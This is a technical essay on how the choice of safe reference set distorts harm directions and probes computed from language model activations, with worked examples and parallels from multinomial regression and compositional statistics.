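# How the choice of reference class distorts harm directions found in language model activations

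## How a harm direction is computed from a safe reference set

A harm direction is a vector meant to point from harmless text toward harmful text, computed from a language model's activations, the numbers it produces internally as it processes text. Researchers usually compute one by running the model on a set of harmful prompts and a set of safe prompts, averaging the activations over each set, and subtracting the safe average from the harmful one. They use the result to flag dangerous requests, to study whether a model represents fraud and violence similarly, and to change what a model writes.

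The vector describes how the harmful prompts differ from one particular safe set, so a different safe set would give a different vector even with the same model and harmful prompts. How much this matters depends on what the safe set contains and how the vector is used.

### Activations, layers and token positions

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token starts out as a list of numbers, typically several thousand of them, and passes through a stack of layers. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, write one layer's work as two additions. If x is the vector at a given token when it enters the layer, then

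x′ = x + Attention(x and the vectors at all earlier tokens)

x″ = x′ + MLP(x′)

Attention brings in information from earlier in the text. The MLP, a small neural network, transforms the information already at the token. Both add their outputs to the token's vector, and this running total is called the residual stream. An activation is the value of the residual stream at one layer and one token.

Which layer and which token to read is a real choice. Early layers mostly carry surface form such as punctuation and word identity, while later ones carry more of the meaning, according to work that *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) builds on. As for tokens, attention only looks backward, so only a token at the end has the whole request in view. A chat model's input also has a second ending, because the software wraps each request in a template whose closing tokens hand the turn to the assistant.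 Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, therefore read activations at two places: the last token of the request, and the last token of the template, where the model computes the first word of its answer. (Harmfulness shows up mainly at the request's last token and refusal at the template's end, as Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, argue.)

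The choice of how to read the tokens can change the harm direction a lot. In *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, Llorente-Saguer (2026) compared two methods in four small chat models. One took the largest value of each coordinate across the prompt's tokens, and the other used only the final template token. At the same layer, the two harm directions were about 73° apart. A harm direction is therefore hard to interpret without knowing its layer and token position. From here on, both are assumed to be fixed, so only the safe set can vary.

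### Subtracting one average from another

Write h(x) for the activation on prompt x. The difference in means is

d = mean of h(x) over the harmful prompts − mean of h(x) over the safe prompts

or, in short, d = mean(harmful) − mean(safe). The version that later papers cite as standard comes from Arditi and colleagues, who were after a refusal direction. They took 128 harmful instructions and 128 harmless ones, computed d at every layer and at every template token after the instruction, and then kept one vector from that pool by trying each candidate on a small held-out set. Many papers go on to divide d by its own length. Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, do so and name the outcome a harmfulness direction. Dividing keeps the direction and throws away the distance between the two averages.

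The vector d includes every average difference between the harmful and safe sets, whether or not anyone would count it as harm. If half the prompts in each set are questions, being a question contributes about equally to both means and drops out when they are subtracted. If nearly all the harmful prompts mention crime and almost none of the safe ones do, d includes crime along with harm, and the subtraction does not separate them.

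The reference class is the kind of text whose average activation the formula subtracts, for instance general instructions. The anchor is the point in activation space that the formula subtracts. In the standard recipe, the anchor is the mean of the reference class, though one could subtract another point, such as the activation on neutral text.

Computing a harm direction twice, on separate halves of the data, shows how much sampling noise affects it. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* reports this test for a direction closely related to the difference in means. It compares the results by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they are parallel and 0 when they are perpendicular. The similarity stayed above 0.97 at every layer across independent splits, so sampling noise is not a serious concern. But both halves have the same reference class, so the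 direction could be perfectly repeatable and still contain a great deal that comes from the safe set rather than from harm.

### What usually goes into the two sets

Most studies take their harmful prompts from a few public collections. AdvBench contains 520 direct instructions to do something harmful. *HarmBench* (2024) is a benchmark for automated red teaming, meaning the search for prompts that get a model to misbehave, and its list of harmful behaviours has become a common source of prompts. *BeaverTails* (2023) has 333,963 question-and-answer pairs built on 16,851 distinct prompts. Annotators labelled the pairs under 14 categories of harm, which is useful for computing a separate vector for each category.

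The safe reference set is very often Alpaca. Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) built it to train a small model to follow instructions. They started from 175 instructions written by people and had an OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, generate about 52,000 more in the same style. They did not design the set as a sample of harmless requests or as a counterpart to AdvBench.

The examples that Arditi and colleagues print show the mismatch. Their harmful sample includes requests for a computer virus, a phishing scam and a way into a secured building. Their harmless sample asks for a memorial day speech, the syntax of a short sentence, and the number of hours a person should sleep. Besides harm, the lists differ in subject matter and in how often the task is an exercise on a piece of text. Harmful and harmless prompts can also differ in punctuation. Llorente-Saguer found that the final punctuation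 mark alone nearly separates AdvBench from Alpaca, and removed it from every prompt before fitting anything.

Alpaca isn't the only safe reference set in use. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares 300 AdvBench prompts with 300 from UltraChat, a collection of chat conversations. Cao and colleagues mix Alpaca with Dolly, another general instruction set. All of these papers use the term "harmfulness", though they compute it with different reference sets.

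### The linear probe as a second route

Instead of subtracting averages, one can train a classifier. A linear probe takes an activation h and computes

probability that the prompt is harmful = σ(w·h + b)

where σ squashes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts the weights w and the constant b until the probabilities match the labels. The weight vector w then serves as a harm direction. Cao and colleagues fit one such probe for each layer and token position, on 432 harmful and 432 harmless requests.

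The difference in means and the weights of a trained probe can point in different directions. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) explains why, using true and false statements rather than harmful prompts. Suppose truth lies along one direction and an unrelated feature varies along another that is not perpendicular to it. The unrelated feature then affects any measurement along the truth direction. A probe trained to classify statements correctly adjusts its weights to reduce this interference, so they can point away from the truth direction. If both classes follow normal distributions with the same covariance matrix Σ, the ideal weights are Σ⁻¹d, which is the difference in means, d, corrected for how the data spread out.

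The probe's direction also depends on the safe set. Owen and Roediger (2014) prove in *The sign of the logistic regression coefficient* that logistic regression gives zero weights exactly when the two class means coincide, and that otherwise w makes an angle of less than 90° with d. Their proof requires the two classes to overlap. Activations rarely meet this condition, because with thousands of coordinates and a few hundred prompts, a flat boundary can usually split the sets perfectly. In practice, researchers add a penalty on large weights, as Cao and colleagues do, and the result then holds even without overlap. At w = 0, with b at its best value, the penalty is flat and the rest of the loss falls fastest in the direction of d. Because the loss is convex (bowl-shaped), the w that minimizes it must make an angle of less than 90° with d.

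An angle that can be anything under 90° is a weak constraint, but a probe still depends on the safe set in two ways, through the average that helps determine d and through the spread used in the correction. Training a probe instead of subtracting averages therefore keeps the reference class's influence but makes it harder to see.

### One harmful request, two references

Subtracting the activation for "How do I get bread to rise in a cold kitchen?" from the activation for "How do I get into my neighbour's house while they're away?" leaves a difference that reflects burglary, but also houses, doors and neighbours, because the bread question involves none of these. If the safe question is instead "How does a locksmith open a door for a customer who has lost the key?", much of what relates to doors and houses cancels, and the difference is closer to unlawful intent.

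A toy example with invented numbers illustrates the size of the effect. The first coordinate represents unlawful intent, and the second represents the topic of locks and houses.

| Request | Activation | Score against the bread reference | Score against the locksmith reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burglary | (1, 1) | 2 | 1 |
| Bread | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Locksmith | (0, 1) | 1 | 0 |

The bread reference gives the direction (1, 1) and the locksmith reference gives (1, 0). The angle between them is 45°, so their cosine similarity is about 0.71. A prompt's score is the dot product of its activation with the direction. The locksmith's question scores halfway between the bread and burglary prompts on the first direction, but the same as the bread prompt on the second.

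Both vectors are valid. The first measures how the request differs from everyday requests, and the second measures how it differs from a lawful request about the same thing. The error is to compute the first and report it as the second. Averaging over hundreds of prompts in each set would remove the influence of locks in particular, but not of whatever topics the harmful prompts share. Researchers can measure the second difference deliberately by using matched prompts, which are harmless requests written to share the topic and wording of harmful ones.

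### Scoring, comparing and steering

"Distortion" here means mistaking a property of the safe set for a property of harm. It takes a different form in each use of the vector.

Aziz and colleagues define a prompt's harmfulness score as s(x) = h(x)·v, where v is the unit-length harm direction, and then set a threshold. This is attractive in deployment because the model already produces the activations, so the probe is the only added computation. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) makes this point about detectors for requests that would help a cyberattack, and also found that probes trained on short inputs failed on long ones.

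A distorted score produces false alarms or misses that depend on some incidental feature of the harmful and safe sets. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) measured this most clearly for harm in *False Sense of Security*. They trained simple classifiers on activations, with Alpaca or Dolly as the safe set, and got accuracy above 98 percent on held-out prompts from the same sources. Then they had GPT-4o rewrite the harmful prompts into harmless ones with the same grammar, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". Across three models, the classifiers flagged between 63 and 92 percent of these rewrites as harmful. When the researchers paraphrased the harmless rewrites from AdvBench and HarmBench, accuracy rose back to between 83 and 100 percent.

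I think the evidence supports a narrower reading, at least for the safe set, than Wang and colleagues' conclusion that probes learn superficial patterns instead of harm. Harmful content and a certain way of phrasing requests occurred together in the training data, and nothing in Alpaca or Dolly separated the two. *Harmfulness Directions in Olmo*, an informal post by Maruyama and Pace, supports this reading. It reports that BeaverTails-against-Alpaca directions already sorted prompts well in a nearly untrained network, and much less well after rewording.

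**Comparing categories of harm.** Here a researcher computes one vector per category and measures the angles between them, with

cos(u, v) = u·v / (|u| |v|)

High similarity between two harm directions suggests that a model represents the harms, such as fraud and violence, in similar ways. Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025), in *Death by a Thousand Directions*, trained 55 category probes against the same 10 Alpaca prompts, compared them geometrically, and also used them for scoring and steering. A shared reference set can inflate the similarity between directions. The fraud vector is mean(fraud) − mean(safe) and the violence vector is mean(violence) − mean(safe), so both subtract the same term. If fraud and violence prompts both differ from Alpaca in tone, that shared difference alone will make the two vectors more similar. A reader could then conclude that the model represents the two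 harms alike, when the similarity reflects how both differ from Alpaca.

Steering a model means adding a multiple of the vector to its activations while it runs, h → h + λv, and observing how the output changes. Aziz and colleagues tried values of λ from 0 to 3 and found that adding their direction could restore refusals of harmful requests in languages where the model had often complied. Steering provides stronger evidence than a score because it shows that the vector affects behaviour, but it does not show which part of the vector is responsible. Adding the full difference d to the activations of the safe prompts moves their average exactly onto the harmful average, so the shift includes tone, topic and everything else that separated the two sets.

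Im and Li (2025) prove in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* that, for paired examples of a behaviour and its opposite, the mean difference is the constant shift with the smallest average squared error. With different negative examples, the best shift would be a different vector, so an effect that a researcher attributes to greater harm might come from less resemblance to an Alpaca instruction.

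## What changes when the reference moves

A study that compares several kinds of harm usually subtracts the same average, taken over activations on safe examples, from each category's average. If the researchers switch to another safe set, every category's vector shifts by the same amount. They can therefore work out which findings depend on the choice of safe set.

### One shift for every category

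Write hᵢ for the mean activation on harm category i, and s for the anchor. The category's vector is

dᵢ = hᵢ − s

Now replace s with a different anchor, s′. The new vector is

dᵢ′ = hᵢ − s′ = (hᵢ − s) + (s − s′) = dᵢ + (s − s′)

The added term, s − s′, does not depend on i, so it is the same for fraud, violence and every other category. The category means stay fixed when the researcher moves the point from which they are measured.

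The identity is exact for raw differences in means. It fails if a researcher divides each vector by its own length, because the lengths depend on the anchor and differ between categories. It is also inexact for trained probes, whose weights depend on more than the means.

### What stays the same

Subtracting one category vector from another cancels the shared term:

dᵢ′ − dⱼ′ = dᵢ − dⱼ = hᵢ − hⱼ

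Any quantity that depends only on these differences is therefore independent of the anchor. This covers more than one might expect:

- The distance between two category means stays the same. If fraud lies nearer to theft than to violence with Alpaca as the safe set, it does so with every other safe set.
- So do the angles of the triangle that the fraud, theft and violence means form with one another.
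- The affine span keeps its dimension. The affine span is the smallest flat surface (a line, a plane or a higher-dimensional equivalent) that passes through all the category means, and for K categories it has at most K − 1 dimensions.
- For any single prompt x, the ranking of the categories by raw dot-product score stays the same. A new anchor adds h(x)·(s − s′) to every category's score, so the top category remains on top.

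The last point doesn't hold when we rank different prompts by their score for one category, because the added amount varies from prompt to prompt. That variation made the locksmith's question look half as harmful as the burglar's.

### What changes

The length of dᵢ changes, because it is the distance from the anchor to the category. A claim that the model places weapons "further from safe" than fraud therefore applies only to the safe set used in the measurement.

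Moving the reference s also changes how close each category is to "general harm". A natural way to get a general harm direction is to average the category vectors, which gives the grand mean (the average of all the category means) minus s. This direction changes as s moves, and a category that looks typical of harm with one reference can look peripheral with another.

Moving the reference also changes the singular values of the vectors, unless the researcher first subtracts the grand mean. Researchers use these values to count how many directions a set of harms occupies.

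Moving the reference also changes cosines, which is easy to miss because cosine similarity has a reputation for being robust. The cosine between two activations is the cosine of the angle they form at the origin, so moving the origin changes it. *COSMIC* (2025), which presents a method for finding refusal directions, defends using cosines to compare activations partly on the ground that they work "without requiring an origin-dependent frame". That is true of scale, since doubling a vector leaves its cosines unchanged, but not of position. The claim would hold for a comparison between two differences with no anchor in common, such as fraud minus theft and violence minus hate speech.

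*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) shows the same sensitivity in cosine similarity, one of the metrics it compares for judging whether a description of a neuron matches what the neuron responds to. Adding 1 to all the activations lowered the score for cosine similarity from roughly 0.9 or higher to below 0.05, on a scale from 0 to 1, but left the other metrics unchanged. The paper recommends Pearson correlation instead, which is the cosine after subtracting the mean.

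### Three harms and four anchors

Suppose a model has these mean activations, with invented numbers:

fraud (4, 1, 0), theft (4, 0, 1), violence (4, −1, −1)

All three have a 4 in the first coordinate and differ in the other two. Their grand mean is (4, 0, 0).

With the anchor at (0, 0, 0), the fraud and theft vectors are (4, 1, 0) and (4, 0, 1), and the cosine between them is 16/(√17·√17) = 0.94. With the anchor at (3, 0, 0), the vectors become (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1), and the cosine is 0.5. With the anchor at the grand mean, they become (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and the cosine is 0.

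| Anchor | Fraud–theft cosine | Fraud–violence cosine | Fraud–general harm cosine | Fraud–theft distance | Fraud–violence distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0) | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.97 | 1.41 | 2.24 |
| (3, 0, 0) | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.71 | 1.41 | 2.24 |
| (4, 0, 0) | 0.00 | −0.71 | undefined | 1.41 | 2.24 |
| (4, 2, 0) | 0.89 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.41 | 2.24 |

So two researchers could both do the arithmetic correctly, yet one could report that the model treats fraud and theft as almost the same and the other that it treats them as unrelated. When the reference is the grand mean, the three vectors sum to zero, so there is no general harm direction.

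With the anchor (4, 2, 0), fraud now has a higher cosine with violence than with theft, although it is closer to theft by distance. This anchor differs from the grand mean along a coordinate that also separates fraud from violence. Seen from the anchor, violence lies almost directly behind fraud, so the angle between them is small even though they are far apart. A safe set could have this effect if its subject matter resembled some harm categories more than others.

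Correcting the overall level of the cosines therefore isn't always enough. *Code-Switching Reveals Language Anchoring in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) estimates the average cosine between unrelated questions and subtracts it as a baseline. This helps when comparing models with different baselines, but subtracting the same number from every cosine cannot restore an order that the anchor has reversed.

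### A formula for the cosine

The example generalizes. Suppose K category means all lie at distance r from a common point m, in mutually perpendicular directions e₁ to e_K of unit length:

hᵢ = m + r eᵢ

Place the anchor at distance D from m, in a direction perpendicular to all of these. If u is the unit vector pointing from the anchor to m, then

dᵢ = D u + r eᵢ

The dot product of two different category vectors is D², because every other term involves perpendicular directions and vanishes. Each vector has squared length D² + r². Hence

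cos(dᵢ, dⱼ) = D² / (D² + r²)

Fraud and theft fit this with r = 1, where D is 4 for the anchor (0, 0, 0), 1 for (3, 0, 0) and 0 for (4, 0, 0).

Here r measures how much the harms differ from one another, and D measures how far the group lies from the anchor. The cosine depends only on their ratio, so a value of 0.9 (D = 3r) could mean either that the harms are close together or that the safe set is far away.

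Ratios of this size occur in language models, at least when the anchor is the origin, meaning that nothing has been subtracted. *Code-Switching Reveals Language Anchoring in Multilingual LLMs* reports average cosines above 0.90 between unrelated questions in several Qwen models. In *Ablating Archetypes*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) sorted activations from the small model Pythia-160m into clusters and compared the cluster centres. The mean cosine was 0.362 before they subtracted the overall mean and 0.002 after. They liken the raw activations to a distant galaxy, whose stars all lie in nearly the same direction from Earth however far apart they are.

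An ordinary safe set is presumably much closer to harmful prompts than the origin is, since both consist of requests in natural language. These figures are therefore weak evidence about D for harm directions. *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* (Gangloff, 2026) provides a closer comparison, reporting mean cosines of 0.68 to 0.84 for vectors of mathematical concepts that share a single baseline. If the formula applied exactly, D for these vectors would be about 1.5r to 2.3r.

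The grand mean lies slightly closer to the categories than the common point m does. Using the grand mean as the anchor gives every pair of categories a cosine of −1/(K − 1), where K is the number of categories. *Exploiting Observation Bias to Improve Matrix Completion* (2023) restates this standard fact about equally spaced points as a lemma. The cosine is −0.02 for 55 categories, which is practically zero, but −0.5 for three and −1 for two.

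In *The consequences of subtracting the mean pattern in fMRI multivariate correlation analyses*, Garrido, Vaziri-Pashkam and colleagues (2013) examined the two-category case in brain imaging. They simulated brain responses to faces and houses with a correlation of 0.3. After they subtracted the mean of the two, the correlation was exactly −1, as it must be for any two conditions. They note that some researchers had read such negative values as evidence of opposing patterns of activity. Someone who centres a small harm taxonomy could make the same mistake on finding that fraud and violence point in opposite directions.

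### Unrelated categories with a cosine of one half

When two harm directions are measured from the same reference, their cosine isn't zero even if the harms are unrelated, so a cosine of 0.5 isn't necessarily evidence of moderate similarity.

Suppose the category means and the anchor are all independent random points in a space of p dimensions, scattered around a common centre with variance σ² in each coordinate. Put the centre at zero. Independent random vectors in high dimensions are almost always nearly perpendicular, a piece of folklore that *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres* (2013) makes precise. The dot product of two category vectors is

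dᵢ·dⱼ = hᵢ·hⱼ − hᵢ·s − hⱼ·s + |s|² ≈ |s|² ≈ pσ²

because the first three terms are small compared with the last. The squared length of each vector is about pσ² + pσ² = 2pσ², so the cosine is about 0.5. These categories have no relationship at all. They get their similarity from the anchor, which appears in both vectors.

Geometrically, any three of these random points are nearly the same distance apart, so they form an almost equilateral triangle with angles of 60°, and the cosine of 60° is 0.5. Anderson, Cobeli and Zaharescu (2023), in *Counterintuitive patterns on angles and distances between lattice points*, work out a similar case for the corners of a high-dimensional cube whose longest diagonal has length 1. From a point at distance D from the cube's centre, almost all corners are about √(1/4 + D²) away, while two random corners are about √(1/2) apart. If the point is itself a corner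 (D = 1/2), the triangle is close to equilateral and the cosine is 0.5. If the point is the centre, the same two corners are at right angles and the cosine is 0. (The paper's abstract describes the triangles as almost equilateral for any point inside the cube, but the distance formula supports that only for points about as far out as the corners.)

The cosine between the directions for two unrelated categories is 0.5 only if the anchor varies as much as the categories do. If the anchor has variance τ² per coordinate and the categories have variance σ², the cosine is about τ²/(σ² + τ²). Averaging over more safe prompts shrinks only the part of τ² that comes from sampling error. So no single threshold for a meaningful cosine applies to every study, and each study needs to estimate the cosine that unrelated categories would have when measured from its own anchor.

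### One dominant direction from 55 perpendicular ones

A researcher can compare categories in pairs or ask how many directions are needed to describe the whole set. The usual tool for the second question is the singular value decomposition of the matrix whose rows are the K category vectors. It finds a series of perpendicular directions, starting with the one that accounts for the largest share of the vectors' total squared length, or energy. If that direction accounts for nearly all the energy, the vectors lie almost along a single line, and the model appears to have one harm direction.

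For the perpendicular categories above, the shares can be calculated exactly. The table of dot products between the K vectors has D² + r² on its diagonal and D² everywhere else. Its largest eigenvalue is KD² + r², and the other K − 1 are all r². These eigenvalues are the squared singular values. Since the total energy is K(D² + r²), the top direction carries a share of

(KD² + r²) / (K(D² + r²))

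If c is the pairwise cosine, this simplifies to c + (1 − c)/K. With many categories, then, the top direction's share is almost the same number as the cosine, and reporting both adds little evidence. (A second lemma in *Exploiting Observation Bias to Improve Matrix Completion* gives the same singular values for equally spaced vectors of unit length.)

For K = 55 the numbers are:

| Distance of anchor, D | Pairwise cosine | Energy on top direction |
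|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | 1.8% |
| r | 0.50 | 50.9% |
| 2r | 0.80 | 80.4% |
| 3r | 0.90 | 90.2% |
| 4.3r | 0.95 | 95.0% |

At D ≈ 4.3r, one direction accounts for 95 percent of the energy, even though the 55 categories differ from one another in 55 perpendicular directions. That direction lies within 2° of u, the line from the anchor to the middle of the harm categories. If the researcher first subtracts the grand mean from the same category means, the energy is spread evenly over 54 directions, and it takes 52 of them to reach 95 percent.

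Shah and colleagues applied the 95 percent threshold to the uncentred weights of their 55 probes and found that one direction met it in all but one layer. Those weights aren't differences in means, so the formula shows only that a shared reference could produce such a result.

The general pattern doesn't require harm categories to be exactly perpendicular, and real ones won't be. *PCA, SVD, and Centering of Data* (Kim and You, 2023) shows that when the average of a set of vectors is long enough relative to their spread, the top singular direction is close to the direction of that average. For harm vectors, the average is the general harm direction. A researcher who extracts the "dominant" harm direction may therefore have used a more elaborate calculation to find little more than the grand mean minus the safe mean.

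Honeine (2014), in *An eigenanalysis of data centering in machine learning*, proves that the eigenvalues before and after centring interlace, so the second-largest uncentred eigenvalue is never greater than the largest centred one. Since the centred eigenvalues are the same for every anchor, moving the anchor can inflate only one direction without limit. A finding that harm occupies several strong directions therefore depends less on the choice of safe set than a finding that it occupies one.

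An uncentred analysis can also miss real structure. *Fast estimation of Gaussian mixture components via centering and singular value thresholding* (Qing, 2026) estimates the number of clusters in a dataset by counting the singular values that stand out above the noise. If two clusters lie far from the origin on the same line through it, an uncentred count finds only one, however much data there is. Centring fixes this because shifting all the points together doesn't change the centred singular values. Harm vectors are measured from the safe mean instead of the origin, so two distinct harms in line with the safe mean would look like one direction at two strengths.

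How much the reference matters in practice probably varies. *The Geometry of Conceptors in Neural-Activation Spaces* (2026) tested several references for depression and for sentiment in five models. It compared a single line along the difference in means with a description that uses several axes. The multi-axis description reconstructed held-out data better in 44 of 45 comparisons. The exception was sentiment in an OLMo model with a negative reference, where the single line had a fidelity of 19 percent and the multi-axis description 4 percent. The main conclusion therefore hardly depended on the reference, but the size of the advantage did. When the reference for depression changed from texts about flourishing to texts in which depression was explicitly absent, the advantage shrank in four of the five models.

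### Could the shared component be harm?

Harmful requests may have something in common, such as an intention to hurt someone, that a harm direction should include. If so, the term D u, which we have so far treated as contamination from the safe set, may partly reflect what these requests share. The cosine of 0.94 between fraud and theft would then measure a real similarity, and subtracting the grand mean would remove it.

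To see why the algebra can't settle this, split each mean into parts. Let b be whatever all the prompts share, g what all the harms share, cᵢ what is particular to harm i, and q what is particular to the safe set, such as Alpaca's resemblance to a list of classroom exercises. Then

hᵢ = b + g + cᵢ and s = b + q

dᵢ = (g − q) + cᵢ

Only the difference g − q appears in the result. In the three-harm example with the anchor at (0, 0, 0), the 4 in the first coordinate might be shared harm, with g = (4, 0, 0) and q = 0. Or the harms might share nothing, with g = 0, and the safe set might be unusual by the same amount in the opposite direction, with q = (−4, 0, 0). The two cases give the same means if b is (0, 0, 0) in the first and (4, 0, 0) in the second, so no distance, cosine, singular value or other quantity calculated from the means can distinguish them.

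Centring doesn't help with this question, because it removes g along with q. If all harms share an intention to hurt someone, the centred vectors don't represent that intention.

This may explain why researchers give conflicting advice. Brzozowski and Chung call the offset a measurement artifact and treat cosines as meaningful only after centring. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* argues that a neuron's average activation has no functional importance, since the next layer's constants could absorb it. But Garrido and colleagues recommend leaving the mean in for most analyses, because the mean over all conditions also contains signal specific to each one, so subtracting it makes every pattern depend on which other conditions the experiment included. For example, the grand mean of a harm taxonomy with ten kinds of fraud and one of violence would lean heavily toward fraud. Honeine considers the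 question open and notes that the data's distance from the origin can be informative.

Much of the disagreement goes away once the question is specific. Centring removes no information about how fraud differs from violence. To find what the two share that lawful requests lack, researchers have to keep a lawful reference and then show that the shared component isn't just a peculiarity of that reference.

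Showing this requires more information than the means contain. One option is an explicit statistical model of the components. *Comparing the similarity and spatial structure of neural representations* (Diedrichsen, Ridgway and colleagues, 2011) developed one for brain imaging, where nonspecific activation strongly affects the correlations between patterns. How well this separates the components depends on the model's assumptions. Another option is to intervene and observe the shared component's effect. When Gangloff strongly amplified mathematical concept vectors built against a single baseline, 94 percent of the words in the output were connectives such as "So" and "Therefore". Neither random directions nor the direction separating mathematical from non-mathematical text had this effect.

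The shared component in that experiment carried the style of a mathematical derivation, so it was more than noise, but it was not the concept of a ring or a group. A shared harm component could likewise have a real and consistent effect on the text that comes from how people phrase harmful requests and not from the harm in them.

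## Reference categories in multinomial and compositional statistics

Statisticians have long had to deal with arbitrary references in regression for outcomes with several unordered categories and in the analysis of proportions. In both fields, they have worked out which results don't depend on the reference, how to choose a good one, and the drawbacks of avoiding the choice. Much of this work applies to harm directions, but some of it relies on properties that activations lack.

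### One category set to zero

Suppose a classifier sorts prompts into safe, fraud and violence. Multinomial logistic regression gives each category k a coefficient vector βₖ and computes

P(category k) = exp(βₖ·x) / Σⱼ exp(βⱼ·x)

where x is a list of the prompt's features, such as an activation. Adding the same vector ν to every β multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by exp(ν·x), so the probabilities stay the same. The data can therefore determine only the differences between the coefficient vectors. The usual solution is to choose a reference category and set its coefficients to zero. Each remaining vector then describes how the log of P(category k)/P(reference) depends on the features.

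*Multiclass classification by sparse multinomial logistic regression* (Abramovich, Grinshtein and Levy, 2020) calls the choice of reference "quite arbitrary". Switching the reference to category h subtracts its coefficient vector, βₕ, from every category's vector, just as changing the reference class shifts every harm vector by the same amount. If the activations in each category are normally distributed with the same covariance Σ, the coefficients for fraud relative to safe are Σ⁻¹d, where d is the difference between the two category means. An ideal linear probe would learn the same coefficients.

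Changing the reference category changes the coefficients, their standard errors and their significance tests, but not the fitted probabilities. In the simplest case, the model has no features, only a constant for each category. With 10 safe prompts, 50 fraud prompts and 40 violence prompts, a non-reference category's constant is log(count/reference count), and its standard error is about √(1/count + 1/reference count).

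| Reference | Category | Coefficient | Standard error | Coefficient ÷ standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Fraud | 1.61 | 0.35 | 4.6 |
| Safe | Violence | 1.39 | 0.35 | 3.9 |
| Fraud | Safe | −1.61 | 0.35 | −4.6 |
| Fraud | Violence | −0.22 | 0.21 | −1.1 |

Both versions give probabilities of 10, 50 and 40 percent. By the usual cutoff of about 2 in the last column, the violence coefficient is significant in the first version but not in the second, because the first test compares violence with safe prompts and the second compares it with fraud. A results table would list both coefficients under "violence", so a reader could easily take either one as a fact about violence alone.

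This invariance depends on the exponential function, which turns a constant added to every score into a common factor that cancels. *A new specification of generalized linear models for categorical data* (2014) tried other functions on a benchmark dataset with four categories, and the fit changed with the reference category. Sablica, Hornik and Rusch (2026), in *Tail variation and separation in reference-ratio categorical regression*, explain that outside the logistic case, the ratio of two categories' probabilities generally depends on both scores, not just their difference.

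### A penalty on coefficient size

The invariance also fails when the researcher penalizes large coefficients, as is usual with activations. If flat boundaries can separate the categories perfectly, scaling the coefficients up always improves the fit, so the logistic model has no finite best fit. Sablica and colleagues prove this result for a wider family of models. Perfect separation is common with activations, so researchers have to add a penalty or stop training early.

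When a model's coefficients are penalized, the choice of reference can change its fitted probabilities. For example, a feature might have the same effect on six kinds of harm. With safe as the reference, all six coefficients are 1. With fraud as the reference, the other five harms have coefficients of 0 and safe has −1. Both versions give the same probabilities, but the sum of the coefficients' absolute values, which an L1 penalty limits, is 6 in the first and 1 in the second. Fitting with the penalty therefore shrinks the first version more and can produce different probabilities.

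Ballout, Garcia and Viallon (2019), in *Sparse estimation for case-control studies with multiple subtypes of cases*, studied this problem in cancer research, where several disease subtypes share one group of healthy controls. This design closely resembles having several harm categories and one safe set. They point out that many practitioners would naturally choose the controls as the reference, but that this is the worst choice when the subtypes are alike. In one simulation where six subtypes had identical coefficients, the method did better with a subtype as the reference than with the controls, where its accuracy in identifying non-zero coefficients never exceeded 0.75 at any penalty strength.

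Ballout and colleagues found a subtler effect in real data. They compared 1,635 women with breast cancer to matched controls on 127 substances in the blood, using the most common of six subtypes as the reference for the others. This method found no substances specific to the reference subtype, which they attribute to its role as the reference. A method without a reference subtype flagged six substances as possibly specific to it. The two methods predicted about equally well, so comparing their accuracy would not have revealed the problem.

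The remedy is to penalize a quantity that doesn't depend on the reference category. *Automatic Response Category Combination in Multinomial Logistic Regression* (2017) penalizes the differences between categories' coefficient vectors, which keeps the fitted probabilities the same for every reference. *A likelihood-based approach for multivariate categorical response regression in high dimensions* (2020) penalizes all the contrasts of interest equally, because penalizing only one minimal set would favour small values for that set over the others. Abramovich and colleagues penalize the number of features with a non-zero coefficient in any category, which is also the same for every reference.

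Another option is to keep a coefficient vector for every category, set none of them to zero, and let the penalty determine the shared vector ν. The penalty then supplies an implicit reference. Ballout and colleagues note that with an L1 penalty, the median coefficient of each feature across the categories is zero. With a penalty on squared size, the mean is zero, because the sum of squared distances is smallest when measured from the mean. A researcher who fits a safe category and several harms with the squared penalty therefore measures them all relative to their average coefficient vector, perhaps without noticing.

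### Three kinds of log-ratio

A composition is a set of positive shares that add up to one, such as the proportions of minerals in a rock or of spending categories in a budget. If one share rises, at least one other must fall, so correlations between shares can be misleading. In the 1980s, the statistician John Aitchison proposed analysing logarithms of ratios between the shares instead.

There are three common versions, which Tang, Nordhausen and colleagues (2026), in *A Critical Comparison of Handling Zeros in High-Dimensional Compositional Count Data*, set out for a composition with D parts:

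- The additive log-ratio is ln(xᵢ/x_ref), where one chosen part is the denominator for all the others.
- The centred log-ratio is ln(xᵢ/g), where g is the geometric mean of all the parts (the D-th root of their product).
- The isometric log-ratio re-expresses the centred values on D − 1 perpendicular axes, which preserves distances. One can choose the axes so that the first is √((D − 1)/D) times the log of part i over the geometric mean of the other parts.

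Suppose that the shares of three parts move from (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) to (0.4, 0.4, 0.2). What happened to the second part?

| Denominator for the second part | Change in log-ratio |
|---|---|
| First part | +0.69 |
| Third part | −0.41 |
| Geometric mean of all three | +0.10 |
| Geometric mean of the other two, scaled as above | +0.12 |

The second part rose relative to the first, whose share shrank, and fell relative to the third, whose share doubled. It hardly changed relative to the geometric mean. These statements are all true, but we can't tell from them how its actual amount changed. If the amounts went from (60, 30, 10) to (30, 30, 15), the second didn't change. If they went from (60, 30, 10) to (80, 80, 40), it more than doubled.

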